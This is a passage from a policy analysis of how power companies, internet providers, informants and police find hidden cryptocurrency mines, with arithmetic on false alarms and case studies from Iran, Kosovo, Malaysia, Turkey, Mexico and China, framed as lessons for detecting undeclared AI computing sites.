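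Detection depends on an honest reading of what the plant generates, and an owner who sells power to a hidden mine has a motive to underreport it. An inspector could check the reported figure by estimating the available power from the river's flow and the height of the drop. One cubic metre of water per second falling 50 metres through a turbine that is 85% efficient yields a little over 400 kW. An inspector would have good reason to visit a station that reports low output in a wet month while its turbines are audibly running.

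If the power station isn't connected to the grid, the authority has no electricity deliveries to compare and may have no meter there either. It would have to inspect the station or require the owner to install a sealed meter on the generator. Kevin Zhang of the mining company Foundry told CNBC in December 2021 that miners had connected to hundreds or thousands of dams in Sichuan alone.

### Confirming a mine from outside

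Nearly all the electricity a rig uses becomes heat, which fans have to carry away. Three S19 Pros give off almost 10 kW, as much as several electric heaters, even in summer. Inspectors who already have an address can therefore use a thermal camera to look for a warm roof or wall, or listen for fans that never stop.

They can also measure the current. Grid voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave, 50 or 60 times a second, but the power supplies in electronic equipment can distort the current they draw. This adds currents at multiples of the grid frequency, called harmonics. *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches* (Dindar and Gül, 2022) proposes identifying mining machines by their particular noise and harmonics.

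Shakoor doubts that either method will work on its own. Many devices make similar sounds and have similar harmonics, and on a shared line the harmonics from different customers mix, which makes any one customer's pattern hard to recognise. Quieter rigs and better ventilation also defeat the older methods based on sound and heat. These are fair objections to searching a whole city this way, but they are weaker when a meter or a line balance has already pointed to a particular building. The inspector then only has to decide between a few explanations, and some of them, such as a heater running in July, are unlikely.

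### Why most alarms are false

Researchers have published few figures on how well these searches work. *Research on monitoring technology of power stealing behavior in bitcoin mining* (Kang, Shang and colleagues, *Energy Reports*, 2022) studies how to detect stolen power at Bitcoin mines by analysing electricity data. In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2025), the Iranian researchers Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri used records from the Markazi power company on 58 customers, some with rigs and some without. Their method breaks each customer's data into simpler patterns over time and combines these with smart-meter readings. Its best accuracy was 85% when the software learned from customers already labelled as miners or non-miners, and 74% when it had to sort them without labels.

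An accuracy of 85% on 58 customers means about 49 were classified correctly and 9 incorrectly, and with so few cases, chance could shift the figure by about nine percentage points either way. Labels are scarce because a power company knows which customers had mining rigs only if it has caught them, so the researchers tried to do without labels. Software that learns from the caught cases may become good at finding careless miners.

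An accuracy of 85% would also be less useful in practice than it sounds, because miners are so rare. Imagine a power company with 1 million customers, 200 of whom are hiding mines. Its test detects 95% of mines and raises a false alarm for only 1% of other customers, which is much better than the Iranian result. The test finds 190 of the 200 miners, but it also flags 9,998 of the other 999,800 customers. Fewer than one in fifty of the 10,188 customers flagged is a miner.

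The general formula for the share of flagged customers who are miners is

share = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of all customers who are miners, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here p is 0.0002, and the result is 1.9%. Lowering f does far more good than raising d. A perfect detection rate would add ten mines to the list, whereas halving the false alarms would remove 5,000 innocent customers from it.

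If the Iranian method wrongly flagged 15% of innocent customers, it would produce about 150,000 false alarms in the same city. Fewer than one in 800 flagged customers would be mining. A power company couldn't visit them all, and cutting off their power without a visit would do more damage than the miners do.

A second test shrinks the list if its errors are independent of the first test's, meaning that it is no more likely to misclassify a customer the first test got wrong than any other customer. The table shows the results for a mediocre second test, which detects 80% of mines and has a 10% false-alarm rate, and for one as good as the first.

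| | Hidden mines on the list | Other customers on the list | Share that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| After the first test | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| After a mediocre second test | 152 | 1,000 | 13% |
| After an equally good second test | 181 | 100 | 64% |

Ten teams each making five visits a day would need about 200 working days to finish the first list, about five weeks for the list from the mediocre second test, and six days for the list from the best test.

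Independent tests are hard to find. A telephone exchange has a flat load, constant heat, noisy fans and many electronic power supplies, so it could trigger every test described so far. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,998 false alarms come from similar sites. Even the better second test would leave all 2,000 on the list, plus 80 others, so inspectors would have more than 2,000 innocent sites to visit instead of 100. Measuring the flatness of the load a second time would be worse still, because it would repeat the first test's mistakes almost exactly. Useful second tests draw on a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's line of business or the internet addresses that its equipment contacts.

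A line balance is also a poor second test for this list. It can't confirm that a paying customer is a miner, because a paying miner causes no loss. Requiring both steady metered use and unexplained losses on the line would exclude most of the mines that the meter screen had found.

A consumption threshold removes most households before the flatness test begins. Inspectors can also record the cold stores and telephone exchanges they have cleared, so later searches start with a shorter list and cost less than the first.

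Each added test misses some real mines. The better second test in the table misses another nine or ten, leaving about 20 of the original 200 undiscovered, and the mediocre one leaves 48. These misses would matter little to a ministry trying to avoid blackouts, but an authority that had to find every AI site might do better to accept the longer list and pay for the extra visits.

### How investigators found mines in Turkey and Mexico

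In late November 2026, unusual electricity consumption led the power company Dicle Elektrik to a cryptocurrency mine in Nusaybin, a district of Mardin province in south-eastern Turkey. The mine was in a neighbourhood where 87% of electricity use was illegal, according to Son Dakika's *Tamirci barakasında kripto üretimi! Harcadığı kaçak elektrik hesaplandı* (2026). The company found 45 mining machines in a shed disguised as a repair shop, calculated that they used as much power in a month as 240 homes, and filed a complaint with prosecutors. Habertürk's *Tamirci süsüyle kripto para ürettiler! Olağan dışı elektrik tüketimiyle tespit edildi!* (2026) also attributes the discovery to the company's technical checks for stolen electricity.

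The numbers are plausible. If the machines were S19 Pros, they drew about 146 kW. That is 0.6 kW for each of the 240 homes, or half the average for an American home.

An ordinary line balance would have been nearly useless there. If a neighbourhood draws 1 MW and pays for only 13% of it, adding a 146 kW mine raises the loss from 87% to just under 89%, but it raises the total supply by 15% at every hour. A jump in the total load of a line or transformer would therefore have been a much clearer sign than the percentage lost. The press reports don't explain how Dicle Elektrik measured the shed's consumption.

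A month earlier, the same company had announced another mine, in a basement in Nusaybin, that used as much power as about 200 homes. Haberler's *Dicle Elektrik, Nusaybin'deki kaçak kripto tesisinde 200 hanelik tüketim tespit etti* (2026) says that police had raided the building. The company may therefore have worked out how much power was stolen only after the mine was found, and the report does not make clear what had led the police there. The headline's statement that the company "detected" this consumption isn't good evidence that the consumption led anyone to the mine.

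In Mexico, the first lead was less technical. In September 2026, authorities closed a mine in Tlaola, a municipality of about 20,000 people in the mountains of Puebla state. The mine was illegally connected to a dam in a federal hydroelectric complex. Francisco Sánchez, the state's security chief, told reporters that miners look for remote places because mining uses a lot of energy and makes a lot of noise, and that this had alerted the authorities. It is unclear from his account, reported in unomasuno's *Desmantelan en Puebla una granja de criptomonedas conectada ilegalmente a una presa* (2026), whether anyone noticed missing electricity before someone heard the noise. Comparing the dam's generation with its deliveries might have exposed the theft, but nothing in his account suggests that anyone did this.

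The size of the mine is also uncertain. unomasuno reported about 300 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid*, citing Reuters, described them as 300 GPUs, reported eight satellite antennas, and called the site the fourth found in the region since early 2025. Aristegui Noticias' *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026) later reported that a search in Tlaola on 11 September had found 1,032 machines. That search came three days after unomasuno's story, so the two counts may come from different stages of the operation or from different sites. The same article also gives 1,032 as the number of coins seized in November, so someone may have confused the two figures.

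Following up on the September case, the authorities flew drones with thermal cameras over the area and found a second site about four kilometres from the first. In early November, Aristegui Noticias reported that the authorities had seized 50 mining units, 100 GPUs and industrial fans there and arrested a man. Local media said that a transformer at the site drew unmetered power directly from the public medium-voltage line.

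The drones worked because the first raid had already narrowed the search to a few mountain valleys, where a hot building stands out against the forest at night. Over an industrial estate, the same thermal cameras would also detect bakeries, laundries and badly insulated roofs, and inspectors would again have a long list of buildings to check.

All these miners, like the ones in Tianjin, were stealing electricity, and most of their sites were far larger than a rack of rigs in a spare room. The cases show that power companies and police can find a mine that steals a hundred kilowatts or more. They provide little evidence about the chances of finding a household that runs three rigs and pays its bill, partly because such a household isn't stealing and power companies outside the countries with bans have no reason to look for it.

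### Loads that electricity data misses

Factories are good places to hide a mine. A plant that draws 2 MW on average would use only 0.5% more with three S19 Pro rigs and 5% more with thirty, and its load probably varies by more than that from week to week. Shakoor describes Iranian factories that shut down production lines that earned less than mining would. The rigs used the electricity that had powered the machinery, so the total hardly changed. Some of these owners also ran rigs on holidays. A factory whose load no longer drops when the workers are away is therefore worth visiting, but this check doesn't work for steelworks, chemical plants and the many others that never stop.

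Miners can similarly hide their electricity use on farms, where irrigation pumps already run for long periods. Shakoor recommends continuous smart metering for both groups. To use the meter data well, the power company would also need to know how much the site is producing, because steady electricity use combined with falling output is more suspicious than either alone.

Miners can split an operation among many sites so that each uses too little electricity to be flagged when customers are screened. CNBC interviewed a Chinese miner, under the pseudonym Ben, who had about 1,000 rigs running on grid power around the country on friends' industrial lines. He said a mine drawing more than 1 MW at one location now counted as sizeable. Medium-sized miners did worse in China's crackdown, according to an expert CNBC quoted, partly because their electricity use was easy to identify.

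The authority can lower the threshold in response, but this puts more innocent customers on the list and makes each discovery less useful. If someone divides 1 MW among 150 homes, finding one of them removes less than 1% of the computing. Splitting also creates problems for the miner. Ben complained that grid power was very expensive, and each extra site needs an internet connection and at least one person who knows what the machines are for.

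Ben kept most of his rigs, about 5,000 of them, on hydropower at two sites in Sichuan of 12 and 8 MW. At one, he had leased an entire power plant that was not connected to the grid. A load of 12 MW would have been obvious in any power company's data, but that site had no customer record to screen, no line loss to measure and no delivery to compare with the plant's output. Officials once became suspicious, and the local government called the plant to ask about his activity. The owner covered for him, and Ben switched off for a few days before starting again.

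Like a private dam, a diesel or gas generator would keep a mine out of the grid's records, though the fuel costs more than most miners can afford. AI computing can be worth much more per kilowatt-hour than mining, so an AI operator who wanted to stay hidden might accept that cost. An investigator could still look for the building's heat and noise, its supply of fuel or water, the people who work there, and its internet connection, which even a miner with a private dam needs to reach a mining pool.

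## Finding miners through network traffic and informants

An internet provider can see that a customer's rigs are communicating with a mining pool, and it usually knows the customer's name and address. Its records can therefore reveal miners who do not show up in electricity data.

### Why a miner has to stay connected

Most rigs and pools communicate through a protocol called Stratum. The rig subscribes to the pool's service and logs in, the pool sends it a job, the rig sends back results, and the pool adjusts the difficulty (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Identification technique of cryptomining behavior based on traffic features*). Few of these results are winning blocks, but a rig must send them to earn anything. *Enhancing DeCrypto* (Koumar, Plný and Čejka, 2023) explains that the pool sets an easier target than the coin's own, so that each rig regularly sends in near misses that prove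 it is working.

A miner can't work offline and connect once a day. Each Bitcoin block builds on the one before it, so whenever somebody adds a block, about every ten minutes, all guesses at the old puzzle become worthless and the rig needs a new job. The few who mine without a pool also need a connection to receive new blocks from the coin's network.

A provider can look for traffic to the addresses that mining pools publish so that miners can join. It can also look for Stratum's fixed commands, which it can read if the miner hasn't encrypted the traffic. *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) describes a system at a university in Chengdu that recognises these commands where the campus network meets the internet, blocks them and locates the machine. The system's main purpose is to remove mining malware, which hijacks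 other people's computers to earn coins for an attacker.

Traffic patterns can also reveal mining, because its connections stay open for a long time and carry little data, in small, frequent exchanges. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the packets in mining traffic were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth in normal traffic.

### What encryption hides

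Most pools now offer encrypted connections, which hide the Stratum commands, but the internet provider still sees the address at each end and the time and size of every packet.

Koumar and colleagues tested a detector on traffic from the Czech Republic's national research network. It combines any Stratum messages it can read, the server name that an encrypted connection often reveals as it opens, and statistics on size and timing. The test covered about 1.08 million flows, each a stream of traffic between two machines. The detector found 363,034 of the 392,577 mining flows, a recall of 92.47%. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 99.99%, with six false alarms among 682,999 other flows. An earlier version had missed 61,300 mining flows, and adding a search for regular repetition cut that to 29,543.

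More than a third of the flows in this test came from mining, a far larger share than on an ordinary network. At the same false-alarm rate, a provider handling a billion flows a day would get nearly 9,000 false alarms. A detector that misses some flows can still catch a rig that runs for months, because it gets many chances, unless it consistently fails to recognise the miner's pool.

To weed out false alarms, Shi and colleagues' software takes a second step: it contacts the suspected server and sends the opening message a miner would send. A pool normally replies in Stratum, even if only with an error message, while an ordinary website doesn't. When they tried this on 149 known pool addresses, 147 replied.

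They then captured six hours of encrypted traffic on a campus network. Of the 28,074 flows, 150 were from mining. On a sensitive setting, the first step found 132 of the 150 but wrongly flagged 3.85% of the others, or about 1,075 flows, so only one alarm in nine was correct. Contacting the servers removed every false alarm and kept all 132 correct ones. Each check takes at most about a quarter of a second, whereas a power company usually has to send someone to inspect a suspicious steady load.

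The test was small, and a pool can defeat the second step by answering only registered customers. The check also shows only that the server is a pool, not who set up the mining. Shi and colleagues note that their system can't distinguish researchers studying mining from real miners.

### The searches in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shanghai

In October 2021, two weeks after China published its national notice, the telecommunications regulator in Jiangsu province announced that a search for miners had found 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, according to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. Many were in Suzhou, Xuzhou and Nanjing. The regulator put their combined hash rate at more than 10 PH/s and their electricity use at 260,000 kWh a day.

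That is 58 kWh a day per address, or a constant 2.4 kW. One S19 Pro draws more than that, and so do three H100s. Adding 2.4 kW to the ordinary home in the previous section would bring its daily use to about 87 kWh, so a power company screening for customers above 100 kWh a day would miss it. Fortune reported that all 4,502 addresses together used about 0.01% of the province's electricity.

The average is rough because several rigs can share one internet address, and one miner may be counted more than once if a home's address changes. The regulator's figures also imply that few of the machines were Bitcoin rigs. The 260,000 kWh a day is nearly 11 MW, but about 90 S19 Pros could produce 10 PH/s on 300 kW, and even old S9s would need only about 1 MW. GPUs mining ether, Ethereum's currency, could explain the difference, since they use a lot of power but add almost nothing to a total measured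 in PH/s. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) reported that a growing number of small operations, some in people's homes, were mining with GPUs at the time.

About 21% of the addresses, or some 945, belonged to government bodies, public schools and enterprises. Staff there may not have done all of the mining. *Jiangsu China Campaigns Against Crypto Mining* (2021), an anonymous blog's English version of the announcement, says that hackers had taken over the machines. The blog is weak evidence by itself, but inspections in neighbouring Zhejiang province support the idea that many were hacked.

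Zhejiang identified 4,699 mining addresses in July 2021, and it traced 183 of them to 78 state-owned entities. In September, inspectors made surprise visits to 20 of these entities and found 14 mining deliberately. In all, 34 entities had mined deliberately, and another 32 had computers or network devices infected with mining malware, according to Forkast. The authorities shut down 68 mining machines and penalised 48 people.

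The traffic analysis may have been right about all 66 of these entities, since mining was taking place at each of them. But nearly half were victims of malware, so an authority needs to inspect the machines before it accuses anyone.

The 68 machines average only two per entity that mined by choice. Few other results from the bans show an authority finding sites this small, and electricity screening would probably have missed two machines in a university building. But inspectors had easier access here than they would to private homes, because a public body can hardly refuse to let them in.

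Authorities in Shanghai seem to have made a similar search. In October 2021 miners circulated a photograph of what looked like a page from a government investigation. It listed miners' internet addresses, the addresses of the pools they were using and the coins they were probably mining, mostly ether. Every miner's address visible on the page belonged to the Shanghai division of China Telecom, a state-owned internet provider. The Block could not confirm where the page came from, but it saw chat messages in which small miners described calls from their internet providers, followed by visits from staff.

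A phone call is quick and may persuade a nervous hobbyist to stop, but visits are much slower. Forkast reported that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. Ten teams each making five visits per working day would need more than eight years to check that many addresses, some of which must have belonged to people whose computers were infected.

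### Pools that left China and relays abroad

Mining pools soon began to withdraw from China. Sparkpool, once the country's largest Ethereum pool, announced it would close. F2Pool, another large pool, changed its terms to refuse customers connecting from China. Its Ethereum hash rate still more than doubled within weeks as miners looked for a new pool. The Block's *China's crypto censorship reaches over news outlets and mining pools* reported that almost all the ten biggest Bitcoin and Ethereum pools had become unreachable from Chinese internet addresses.

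Blocking pools makes mining harder, but it also makes miners harder to find. A rig that connects directly to a known pool reveals its internet address every time it sends in a result. If the pool is blocked, casual miners may give up, but determined ones send their traffic through a relay, a server abroad that passes messages on, so the internet provider sees only a connection to the relay. Blocking may still be worthwhile for a ministry trying to save electricity, because it discourages casual miners. An authority that wants to find every machine might do better to leave the pools open for a few weeks and record who connects.

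The authority can add relays to its list of suspect addresses, but the list will never be complete. *Under the Dark* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found 7,629 "stealthy" mining pools in 59 countries, using a total of 19,601 domain names and internet addresses. Criminals run some of these pools to collect earnings from mining malware, so the number of pools doesn't show how many miners were evading bans.

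Searching network traffic for the rhythm of mining still works to some extent when the address is unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues report that the main mining programs encrypt their messages but don't disguise the pattern in which they send them. A virtual private network (VPN), which wraps all of a customer's traffic in one encrypted connection, makes that pattern harder to see. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) tested miners' traffic through two commercial VPNs and found that detection got worse, partly because a miner sends so little data that other traffic can hide it. Many people use VPNs for ordinary work, so using one is poor evidence of mining.

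A mine can bypass domestic internet providers by using a satellite link, which the mine in Tlaola, Mexico, seems to have had. If the satellite company is foreign and won't cooperate, the authority has no traffic to examine.

### Tips, neighbours and utility staff

Somebody may still hear the fans or know what the machines are for. Iran has tried hardest to use such people as informants. *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* (Sykes, 2021) reported in May 2021 that the government had enlisted spies to find miners who hid computers everywhere from homes to mosques. The 50 licensed mines were using 209 MW, and 85% of mining was unlicensed. If that percentage refers to electricity, the unlicensed mines were using nearly 1,200 MW.

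Five years later the authorities were still asking for help. Mostafa Mashhadi, a deputy energy minister, said they routinely offer rewards for tips about illegal mines, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). The article gives neither the size of the rewards nor the number of mines found. Iran presumably thinks the tips are worth paying for, but they have not been enough to stop illegal mining, and Mashhadi expressed frustration that it continued.

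Noise is the sign of mining that neighbours are most likely to notice, and it alerted the authorities to the mine in Tlaola. Even a few rigs may be audible through the wall in a block of flats, but they may not be in a detached house or a factory.

Neighbours may also notice dim lights, because the current a mine draws lowers the voltage for everyone further along the same line. The drop is roughly the current multiplied by the resistance of the wires. Three S19 Pro rigs on a 230-volt supply draw about 42 amperes, which lowers the voltage by 8.5 volts, or nearly 4%, if the shared wires have a resistance of 0.2 ohms. Few people would notice a steady drop of that size. Thirty rigs would need about 420 amperes, enough to blow the fuses on many neighbourhood lines and prompt the whole street to call the power company. Complaints about voltage are therefore more likely to expose a large mine on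 a weak rural line than a few rigs in a city.

Meter readers and repair crews see more than neighbours do, because they can recognise a bypassed meter and know which farms don't need a new transformer. But a miner can pay them to keep quiet, so a reward has to compete with the bribe. The owner of a large mine may be able to outbid the government, though somebody with three rigs can't offer much.

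A GPU miner told The Block that hiding rigs in a factory depends heavily on personal relationships, because somebody might report them. A miner who used the pseudonym Lee told Forkast, in *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*, that he still had more than 20 machines spread over five rural sites. Suppose one person at each site knows about the machines, and each has a 5% chance of reporting them in a given year. The chance of at least one report is

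1 − 0.95^n

where n is the number of sites, if the informants act independently. For five sites it is 23%. For 1 MW divided among 150 homes it is more than 99.9%, so the operator will almost certainly lose a site within the year. But the expected loss is only seven or eight homes out of 150. A tip does much more damage if the authority can use the first site to find the others, for instance through payments to the householders or a shared account at a pool.

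Rewards also encourage people to report neighbours they dislike, or any house with a loud air conditioner. Paying only after inspectors have found a mine discourages careless tips, but inspectors still have to visit to check each one, which can put an innocent family through a search.

### How the methods compare

| | Electricity screening | Pool traffic | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Smart meters and many visits | Monitoring equipment at internet providers | Rewards and visits |
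| Best at finding | Large, steady loads on the grid | Rigs of any size connected directly to a pool | Sites that people can hear or help to run, including off-grid ones |
| Often misses | Small paid loads and off-grid power | Relays and foreign satellite links | Quiet sites with loyal helpers |
| Who may be wrongly accused | Owners of cold stores and pumps | People whose computers were hacked | Unpopular neighbours |

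Traffic analysis detects smaller sites than electricity screening does and produces a list of suspected sites faster, at least in a country where the state controls the internet providers. It is also more intrusive, since somebody has to examine every customer's connections to find a few miners.

A traffic check is a good second test for a list drawn from electricity data, because a cold store has no reason to contact a mining pool. In the previous section's example, that list held 190 mines and 9,998 innocent customers. Suppose the traffic check wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand and recognises 88% of the mines, the share of mining flows that Shi and colleagues detected. The list would shrink to 167 mines and ten innocent customers, which ten teams could visit in four days.

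If half of the miners use relays that the traffic check can't recognise, it confirms only about 84 of the 190. The other 106 are still among the roughly 10,000 customers it didn't confirm, so an authority that has to find every site can't rule those customers out.

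## Raids, seizures and penalties in Iran, Kosovo and Malaysia

Once authorities have the address of a suspected mine, they must enter the building, show that the machines inside break a rule, seize them and give the owner a reason not to buy more. Iran and Malaysia have raided thousands of sites. Kosovo has raided far fewer, and at first it had hardly any law to rely on.

### From a suspect address to a seizure

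The power company often knows which building to visit, but it usually needs the police to get in. In Malaysia, the two tend to go together. Police seized 75 machines in a joint operation with the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), in July 2026, according to Awani's *Polis rampas 75 mesin lombong bitcoin haram di Teluk Intan* (2026). Iran's state power company, Tavanir, relies on the economic security police to help it track and confiscate rigs, but IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) notes that the police often face other demands.

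On 22 and 23 July 2026, police in the southern Malaysian state of Johor arrested three men accused of running 71 cryptocurrency mining machines in four rented houses and shops. According to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026), the group had bypassed the electricity meters of the utility TNB and mined coins worth RM80,000 to RM100,000 in about a month. Police seized the machines, laptops, routers, phones, keys and two vehicles. The phones and routers may be more useful to investigators than the mining machines, since they could reveal the mining pool and anyone else involved.

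The three men, a manager and two technicians, each earned about RM5,000. Their pay came to less than a fifth of the takings. The group had rented the premises through a third party. If somebody else owned the rigs, that person lost 71 machines and three employees but could still start again.

Police have to prove different things in the three countries. In Malaysia, a cable that bypasses the meter is evidence of theft, whatever the machines were computing. In Iran, merely possessing unregistered mining equipment can lead to confiscation and a fine of up to three times its value, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. Officials can therefore seize machines that aren't running. In July 2025, power company staff in Alborz province, next to Tehran, intercepted a vehicle carrying 26 mining machines.

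Kosovo's police made a similar stop in January 2022 on much weaker legal ground. They found 116 graphics cards, 17 processor boards and 50 fuses in a vehicle near Drenas. They seized everything, passed the case to customs and informed a prosecutor, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022). The parts were probably for mining, but they were not in use when police found them.

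A possession rule for AI chips, like the limit Scher and colleagues propose, would depend on a register of lawful chips. GPUs are ordinary products, so possessing an unregistered one would be suspicious only if the law required registration, whereas an unlicensed ASIC is suspicious anywhere in Iran.

### Licences and seasonal bans in Iran

Iran recognised mining as a lawful industry in 2019. Miners had to identify themselves, pay a set tariff for their electricity and sell their coins to the central bank (Rappler, 2021). Ordinary electricity is so cheap that miners were tempted to stay unlicensed. Tavanir estimates that consumers pay a tenth of what their power costs to produce.

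The seasonal bans made a licence even less attractive. President Hassan Rouhani announced the first on 26 May 2021, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that it ended on 22 September for licensed miners only. The next ban began on 28 December and was due to last until 6 March 2022. A licensed miner who obeyed both bans would have been shut down for about 187 of the 284 days between 26 May and 6 March. In June 2022 the government cut power again, to 118 licensed farms, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*.

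ITPro's *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to avoid nation-wide energy blackouts* reports that Iran's winter ban was supposed to free 209 MW, the same amount Tavanir had said the 50 licensed centres were using in May 2021. The government seems to have expected the whole saving to come from licensed miners, whose addresses it already had. Unlicensed miners were breaking the law before the ban and could continue as before.

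An AI licence could fail in the same way. If a government suspends licensed operators whenever it is worried, but rarely finds unlicensed operators, some operators will leave the register. The authority would then lose the list that makes unlicensed ones easier to find.

### How many machines Iran has seized

In 2021 Tavanir reported that it had identified 5,380 unauthorised farms and seized 216,758 pieces of hardware, according to Forkast's *Iran closes down more unauthorized crypto mining farms*. In February 2025 the company put the number of confiscated machines at over 240,000. By late July the figure was over 250,000, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025).

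These totals cover more than one year, though it is less clear when the count began. Iran International's earlier article reports that the authorities seized the 240,000 machines over the previous three years. That would be about 80,000 a year. Since the period excludes most of 2021, the overall total would be around 457,000.

Other figures fit a single running count better. The Blockworks headline, from the summer of 2022, puts that year's seizures at just over 9,000. The total rose by only about 10,000 between February and July 2025, during what Iran International describes as a surge. Both rates are well below 80,000 a year. If Tavanir has been adding to the same count since before 2021, it seized about 23,000 machines between autumn 2021 and early 2025, or roughly 7,000 a year. Most of its seizures would then date from 2021 or earlier, when some very large illegal mines had yet to be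 found. In June 2021 police took 7,000 machines from one farm, their largest haul until then, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date* (2021).

Tavanir's estimate that the 240,000 machines used 800 MW also looks high. It implies 3.3 kW each, about as much as an S19 Pro. Machines from a later campaign in Tehran province averaged 2.3 kW, and at that rate the 240,000 would have used 550 MW.

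The Tehran campaign is more informative about small sites. The Iranian news agency WANA reported that Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the province's electricity distribution company, said the company had uncovered 104 illegal farms with 1,465 machines that drew 3,359 kW in total. That is an average of 14 machines and 32 kW per site, about as much power as 27 to 32 H100-equivalents would need. In neighbouring Alborz, officials closed 26 farms between March and June 2025 and seized 168 machines, an average of six or seven per farm.

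| Campaign | Machines | Sites or raids | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, reported in 2021 | 216,758 | 5,380 sites | 40 |
| Tehran province, 2025 | 1,465 | 104 sites | 14 |
| Alborz province, March to June 2025 | 168 | 26 sites | 6–7 |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 75,578 | 3,049 raids | 25 |
| Johor, July 2026 | 71 | 4 sites | 18 |

At 2.3 kW per machine, an average site in Alborz drew about 15 kW. That is within the range for eight to sixteen H100s, which the expert quoted earlier said is the smallest set that might run a frontier model. Iranian officials can evidently find and raid dozens of sites of that size.

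However, Beklou said that over 95% of the machines in Tehran used unauthorised connections, which made them easier to find because the power company could look for missing electricity. This figure may overstate how common power theft is among the province's illegal miners. Those who pay for their electricity are harder to detect, so a search like this would find fewer of them even if they were common.

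Tavanir's Mohammad Allahdad said that high electricity use and surveillance cameras at an abandoned house or an empty shop are also warning signs. The company pays up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300, for a tip. In the village of Khabineh, near the southern city of Ahvaz, a mine with 108 rigs in an abandoned factory lowered the voltage so much that residents complained.

### Protection and penalties in Iran

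Miners have also put rigs in mosques and schools, where electricity is free or subsidised. Someone in charge of the building presumably knows about the machines, and raiding a mosque or school is more awkward than raiding an empty warehouse.

Parts of the Iranian state also have a use for cryptocurrency. In June 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Nobitex, the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It accused Nobitex of handling hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Revolutionary Guard, according to The National. Officials who need coins to get around sanctions may leave some miners alone. But the accusation concerns an exchange, so it is weak evidence that anyone is protecting particular mines, and much weaker than the evidence against Xiao Yi in China.

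Customs records won't show who has mining machines, because smugglers bring them in by boat and through unofficial border crossings. In late 2024 the communications ministry told large online retailers to stop advertising the machines and courses on how to run them. This makes it harder for beginners to start, but people who already know a smuggler can still buy machines.

On 2 December 2026, Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill with tougher penalties, the Russian news agency Prime reported. Anyone who mines with unauthorised electricity, gas or other fuel would have to pay two to four times the cost of what they used. The state would keep the machines, and repeat offenders could go to prison. Because the bill covers gas and other fuel, it would also apply to miners who run private generators off the grid.

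The size of the payment will depend on whether it is based on the full cost of the electricity or the subsidised price. An S19 Pro uses about 28,500 kWh in a year. Suppose that power costs 5 US cents per kWh to generate and consumers pay a tenth of that. For a miner caught after a year, four times the full cost would be about $5,700, but four times the subsidised price would be only $570. The smaller payment would be less than half of what the electricity cost to produce, and losing the machine would be the more serious penalty.

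### Kosovo's emergency ban

Kosovo announced its ban on 4 January 2022, during a power crisis. One of its two coal-fired power plants had shut down, and the country was importing over 40% of its electricity at very high prices. Police began raids within two days.

On 8 January the police seized 272 Antminers, Bitmain's ASIC machines, and arrested one person in the northern municipality of Leposavic. They seized another 39 machines near the capital, Pristina, the same day. By 12 January the total was nearly 430, according to RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times*. The Leposavic raid accounted for more than 60% of these, so the police had found one fairly large mine and several small ones.

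Finance minister Hekuran Murati said equipment like this would use about 300,000 kWh a month, as much as 500 homes, at a cost of €60,000 to €120,000. If he meant the 272 machines from Leposavic, each would draw about 1.5 kW, which is plausible for older models.

Residents of Leposavic and three other mostly Serb municipalities in northern Kosovo had not paid for electricity since 1999, and the government put the unpaid bill at about €12 million a year. A miner in Leposavic who called himself Dragan told RFE/RL that he earned up to €2,000 a month from equipment on the balcony of his flat. When the government announced the ban, he decided to stop before the police had approached him, because he was afraid of losing machines worth €20,000 to €30,000.

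His reaction is evidence that a few well-publicised raids can persuade miners to switch off. It doesn't show how long he stayed off, and a miner can restart a rig on a balcony in minutes.

Some miners in the north were still working 15 months later. Police seized 174 devices in Zubin Potok, another of the four municipalities, on 14 April 2023 and 20 more on 16 April. IntelliNews reported that economy minister Artane Rizvanolli blamed the unpaid bills for encouraging the mines. One of her advisers said that confiscating machines in the north had saved the state about €2 million a year in electricity. That estimate is reasonable, since the 466 machines from the Leposavic and April 2023 raids would use about 6 million kWh a year at 1.5 kW each, worth €1.2 million to €2.5 million at the prices Murati quoted. But the saving lasts only if the owners don't replace the machines.

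The ban's legal basis was doubtful. It relied on emergency energy measures valid for at most 60 days, and Kosovo had no law on mining. Arber Jashari, a legal expert, argued that the government could restrict electricity use in an emergency but had no proper basis for banning mining. Owners could also point out that they had bought their machines lawfully. Ardian Alaj, who co-owns a cryptocurrency exchange, said importers had paid about 29.5% in customs duty and value-added tax on the machines. A day after the ban was announced, sellers were still offering new machines online, including a batch of 100 Antminers.

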